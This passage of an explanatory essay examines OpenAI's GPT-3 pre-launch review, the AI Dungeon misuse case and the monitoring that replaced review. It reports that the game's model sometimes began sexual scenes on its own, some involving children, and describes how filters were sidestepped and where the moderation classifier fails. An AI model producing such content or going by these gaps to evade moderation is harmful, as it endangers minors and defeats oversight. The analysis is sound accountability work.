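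The conflict of interest is sharper in a rule that OpenAI clarified in October 2026, which forbids customers from using its models or their output to train substitutes for those models. OpenAI says the rule is for safety, because a model trained this way can gain capabilities without the original's safeguards. The rule also protects OpenAI from competitors, and OpenAI decides who gets an exception.

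## Whether the review worked, and why it ended

A pre-launch review can only catch problems visible before launch. In the best-documented misuse of GPT-3, OpenAI stepped in about nine months after the product involved began using the model, despite public warning signs from the start.

### AI Dungeon

The product was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that Latitude, a startup in Utah, released in December 2019. Players type what their character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. The game ran on GPT-2 at first. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), it attracted 100,000 players in its first month. Within days of the launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton acknowledged on Reddit that the game sometimes brought up sexual themes unprompted. In the early months, players also reported publicly that it sometimes wrote children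 into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that removed suggestions containing certain words, but some players thought this improved the erotic writing because the model used euphemisms instead.

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to GPT-3 and promoted Latitude's game as an example of what the API could do. OpenAI required most customers to use its filters for profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. OpenAI said that a new monitoring system revealed in April 2021 that some players were typing words that led the game to write sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately.

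The filter Latitude turned on at the end of the month worked badly. Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop" without getting a warning. They were also angry that staff would read flagged stories, including private ones about adults. Latitude said the filter was aimed only at sexual content involving minors, but one player quoted in Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* predicted that the bans would gradually widen. OpenAI widened its own ban that November, prohibiting adult content in general.

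Another player used a security flaw to download several hundred thousand stories the game generated over four days in April. In a sample of 188,000, 31% contained words suggesting sexually explicit content. A word search can't show how many of these involved children, and Latitude allowed consensual adult content. But if the figure is roughly right, sex was one of the main things people used the game for, and a reviewer could hardly have missed it.

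### Who found the problem

OpenAI and Latitude each took credit for raising the matter. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude wrote that it noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing such stories and took the matter to OpenAI. OpenAI then changed its content policy to forbid them. Latitude feared that OpenAI would shut the game down unless it either wrote its own filter very quickly or adopted OpenAI's, which also blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

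Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, supports OpenAI's version. In an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he wrote that he discovered the problem in spring 2021. He also cited an analysis that found more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd". This was probably the same player's analysis, so it doesn't independently confirm the 31% figure.

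Both accounts may be true, since Latitude could have come across published stories while OpenAI's monitoring was finding private ones. Adler said in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a podcast from The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI had no content policy when he joined in December 2020. It had rules about what an application could be for but few about what the text could contain, which may explain why it had to change a policy to ban sexual stories about children.

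Latitude and Adler agree that players were not always to blame. Adler wrote that the AI sometimes started the sexual scenes itself. Latitude found unsafe material in the data it had used to adapt the model to its game, and said that OpenAI's original model contained some too. Latitude's automatic bans therefore hit some players for text they hadn't written. OpenAI partly conceded the point in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), which says the company filtered GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have because it first thought of the model as an internal research project.

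In November 2021, OpenAI said the reason for the wider ban on erotica was that its systems were too unreliable. Adler wrote that after months of debate, the team was mainly concerned about users' growing attachment to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. He added that OpenAI lacked the tools to manage erotic uses safely, which overlaps with the company's explanation.

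Latitude and OpenAI settled the dispute with a compromise in August 2021, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*. When a player's input triggered OpenAI's filter, Latitude's own models would write the reply. Players got slower responses but fewer wrongful flags. OpenAI could not stop another model from producing some of the text it had blocked on its own.

### A limit of review or a failure to apply it

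It isn't clear whether OpenAI put AI Dungeon through the review that later developers faced. The game switched to GPT-3 in July 2020, two months before OpenAI published its reviewers' questions. It would have done badly on them because players could type anything, the model could reply with almost anything, and there was no mandatory filter. The later request form also asked for a video that included an inappropriate input, and anyone who tried one in AI Dungeon or read the game's Reddit forum would have seen the problem.

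This looks mostly like a failure to apply the review. The exemption from the filters is especially hard to defend, since OpenAI was relaxing a safeguard for one of its most open-ended applications. The filter was poor, which is a partial excuse. Adler called it "really, really inaccurate", and it would have spoiled much of the game. But OpenAI could have delayed the launch until it had a better filter.

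A reviewer could have predicted that some players would misuse the game, but not how many would or how they would get around a filter. OpenAI needed to see the traffic to learn that. A stricter review in 2020 would probably have made the game safer, but OpenAI would still have needed the monitoring it built in 2021.

### The misuse OpenAI had not expected

In March 2022, OpenAI said it had "detected and stopped hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3. It had at first concentrated on influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread misleading political content, but the misuse it found was much more varied. It gave two examples, spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

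The use-case guidelines already prohibited spam, but OpenAI admitted that it had misjudged which kinds of misuse would be common. It also said it had been slower to deal with misuse when it had no clear policy on it, as may have happened with AI Dungeon.

The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret. OpenAI had tens of thousands of developers by then, but it did not say how many of the offenders were developers, how many were users of other people's products, or how many had passed a review. Some would never have needed one. For example, monitoring could address a spammer who generated advertisements in a personal account and pasted them into emails, but pre-launch review could not, because the spammer had no application to launch.

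OpenAI also tested one of the review's main conditions, its limits on how much text an application could generate. It had set these limits because earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles by hand. In a pilot, it let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had "little effect on policy violations". OpenAI came to think that short posts might be more dangerous, because they could draw attention to misleading content that already existed.

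This result undermines much of what reviewers did, since the request form asked about length. If length made little difference to violations, developers who shortened their outputs to win approval did so needlessly. But OpenAI published no figures from the pilot, and the customers it picked were probably better behaved than average. The pilot also tested only length, so a filter or a human check might still have prevented many violations.

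### What a high approval rate can mean

OpenAI made one public statement about the review's results, after the review had ended. A spokesperson told TechCrunch in March 2023 that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* repeated the statement, also without a number. OpenAI does not seem to have published a count of refusals, so the "overwhelming majority" could be 85% or 99%.

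OpenAI offered the high approval rate as a reason for dropping the review, but the rate can't show that the reviewers were mostly wasting their time. In each of the three columns of invented figures below, developers submitted 1,000 applications and OpenAI approved 950.

| Hypothetical figures | Needless review | Useful review | Lax review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications submitted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
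| Applications approved | 950 | 950 | 950 |
| Approved only after safety changes | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Harmful applications approved | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmful ideas dropped before applying | 0 | 300 | 0 |

OpenAI's statement is consistent with the scenarios in all three columns. In the first, every developer had a harmless product and OpenAI refused 50 of them for no good reason. In the second, the review made 200 products safer and kept 300 bad ones from being submitted. In the third, reviewers approved too many products.

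There is some evidence for the second column. OpenAI published its guidelines in advance, so a developer planning a tweet generator after February 2021 had little reason to apply. The company also gave feedback with its refusals, and a product that failed once and passed later might count as approved. It is not known how often either happened. The most useful evidence would come from comparing policy violations in applications launched before and after October 2022, adjusted for product type. OpenAI may well have the data for this, but nobody outside the company does.

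If nearly everyone passed, the review mostly delayed developers OpenAI had no objection to. In the hypothetical, 19 developers waited and passed for each one OpenAI refused. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on how bad the refused applications were and how quickly OpenAI could have caught them after launch.

### Monitoring as a replacement

The spokesperson's other reason was that OpenAI's monitoring had "significantly improved" over the previous year. Good evidence supports at least part of this claim.

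In August 2022, two months before OpenAI stopped making developers wait for pre-launch review, its researchers Markov, Zhang and colleagues described a new moderation model in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They trained it to recognise sexual, hateful, violent and harassing text, as well as text about self-harm. It gave separate scores for three especially serious kinds of content: sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and graphic violence.

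The main difficulty was that harmful text was rare. Only about 3.4% of random samples of API traffic fell into any of the categories, so people labelling them would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. The researchers instead used an early version of the model to score a large batch of traffic. They sent people the samples rated as likely to be harmful and those with the most uncertain scores, along with some random ones. They then trained a new version on the labels and repeated the process. About 40% of the samples chosen this way were harmful.

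Adding real traffic to the training data greatly improved the detection of harmful text. The researchers scored models from 0 to 1, with high scores only for those that found most of the harmful text without raising many false alarms. A model trained on public and artificial examples scored 0.086 for self-harm, and adding 60,000 labelled samples from the API raised its score to 0.621. This supports OpenAI's argument for releasing the model in steps, because the company could not have collected those samples before it had customers.

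The results varied a lot by category. The model scored 0.911 for sexual content involving minors and 0.843 for hateful content, so it would probably have caught the AI Dungeon stories and the racist role-play. It scored only 0.453 for harassment, and OpenAI left that category out of the tool it gave developers while it worked on improvements. Only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested the model on those languages. It also had trouble with deliberate misspellings.

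A bigger gap is that the model did not check for spam, fraud or misinformation. It would not have caught a politely worded advertisement for a useless medicine, although OpenAI had said five months earlier that medical spam was one of the things that had surprised it. The company also had staff who investigated suspicious accounts, and it could look for unusual patterns of use, but it published much less about how well those methods worked.

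The moderation model also could not identify what a product was for. A reviewer could ask whether a person checked the decisions of a tenant-screening tool, but the model would receive only a series of inoffensive summaries. Monitoring was probably better than a two-minute video for finding offensive text, but worse for finding a harmful product that produced ordinary-looking text.

### Staff, developers and rivals

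OpenAI also had commercial reasons to end the review. Once anyone in a supported country could sign up, OpenAI could expect more requests for review, and each one took up an employee's time. That workload can explain OpenAI's decision in autumn 2022. TechCrunch pointed out that automation reduced the review staff's work and let OpenAI accept more applications. It also cited pressure to make a profit after a multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft, but that investment can't explain the decision because Microsoft didn't announce it until January 2023.

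Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told TechCrunch in 2023 that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers".

Competition is harder to assess. The rival with the fewest restrictions was EleutherAI, a volunteer group formed in July 2020 to reproduce GPT-3 and give it away. It released smaller models in 2021. From 9 February 2022, anyone could download its 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, under a licence that allowed commercial use, and applications built on it did not need approval.

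EleutherAI objected to restricted access in principle. *Why Release a Large Language Model* argued that safety researchers needed the models themselves, and that well-funded bad actors could build their own anyway. It compared commercial APIs to "security theatre", because putting a model behind one cost a large company almost nothing and let it claim to have made the world safer. This criticism is unfair to OpenAI's API as a whole, since the company could not have stopped hundreds of people from misusing a model they had already downloaded. It applies better to the review alone, because OpenAI has not shown how many of those people the review would have stopped.

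GPT-NeoX-20B was not a full substitute for GPT-3. In EleutherAI's *Announcing 20B* (2022), it averaged 49.3% on seven standard language tests, compared with 54.0% for OpenAI's largest GPT-3 model and 48.6% for the second-largest. EleutherAI advised against using it in a commercial product without careful consideration. But a developer whom OpenAI had refused could now use a model about as good as the second-largest GPT-3, so a refusal was less effective than in 2020.

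Commercial rivals had rules much closer to OpenAI's. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, released a model slightly larger than GPT-3 in August 2021 and let anyone sign up to try it, three months before OpenAI dropped its waitlist. But it capped how much text users could generate. Developers who wanted to serve customers at scale had to apply for a custom model, and AI21 Labs said it reviewed every application manually. It was also less strict than OpenAI in that it used no toxicity filters, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*. By August 2024, AI21 Labs' *Responsible use* allowed developers to launch without additional approval, but it is unclear when the company made the change.

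Cohere, a Canadian company, opened its API to the public on 15 November 2021, three days before OpenAI ended its waitlist. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rival Cohere launches language model API* (2021) reported that customers had to follow Cohere's usage guidelines or risk losing access. An undated copy of Cohere's *Usage Guidelines* also requires every developer to describe a use case and have Cohere approve it, a rule that probably dates from around this period. Cohere's *Introducing Classification Endpoint*, a release note from the spring of 2022, said that customers no longer had to wait for "Full Access approval" to train custom versions of its models, so Cohere already had some kind of approval process and was loosening it. Cohere's later rules let most developers go live at once, and only those with sensitive uses must wait for its safety team to approve them individually.

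OpenAI was therefore not obviously stricter than its commercial rivals in 2021, and there is no clear sign that either rival dropped approval first. Competition may still have mattered in individual cases. Adler said that when another developer allowed a use without a particular safeguard, this was "a meaningful consideration" in whether OpenAI would allow it too. The reasoning was that a refusal achieved little if the customer could go elsewhere, and he worried that companies would keep undercutting one another's safeguards. Latitude did change its main AI provider after the dispute over AI Dungeon, and AI21 Labs later named it as a customer.

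In OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2 June 2022), OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that providers publish rules against misuse and build systems to enforce them. These systems "may include" rate limits, content filters, monitoring and "application approval prior to production access", so a company could follow the recommendations without requiring approval. OpenAI was still reviewing every application before launch at the time, but less than five months later it stopped making developers wait for review.
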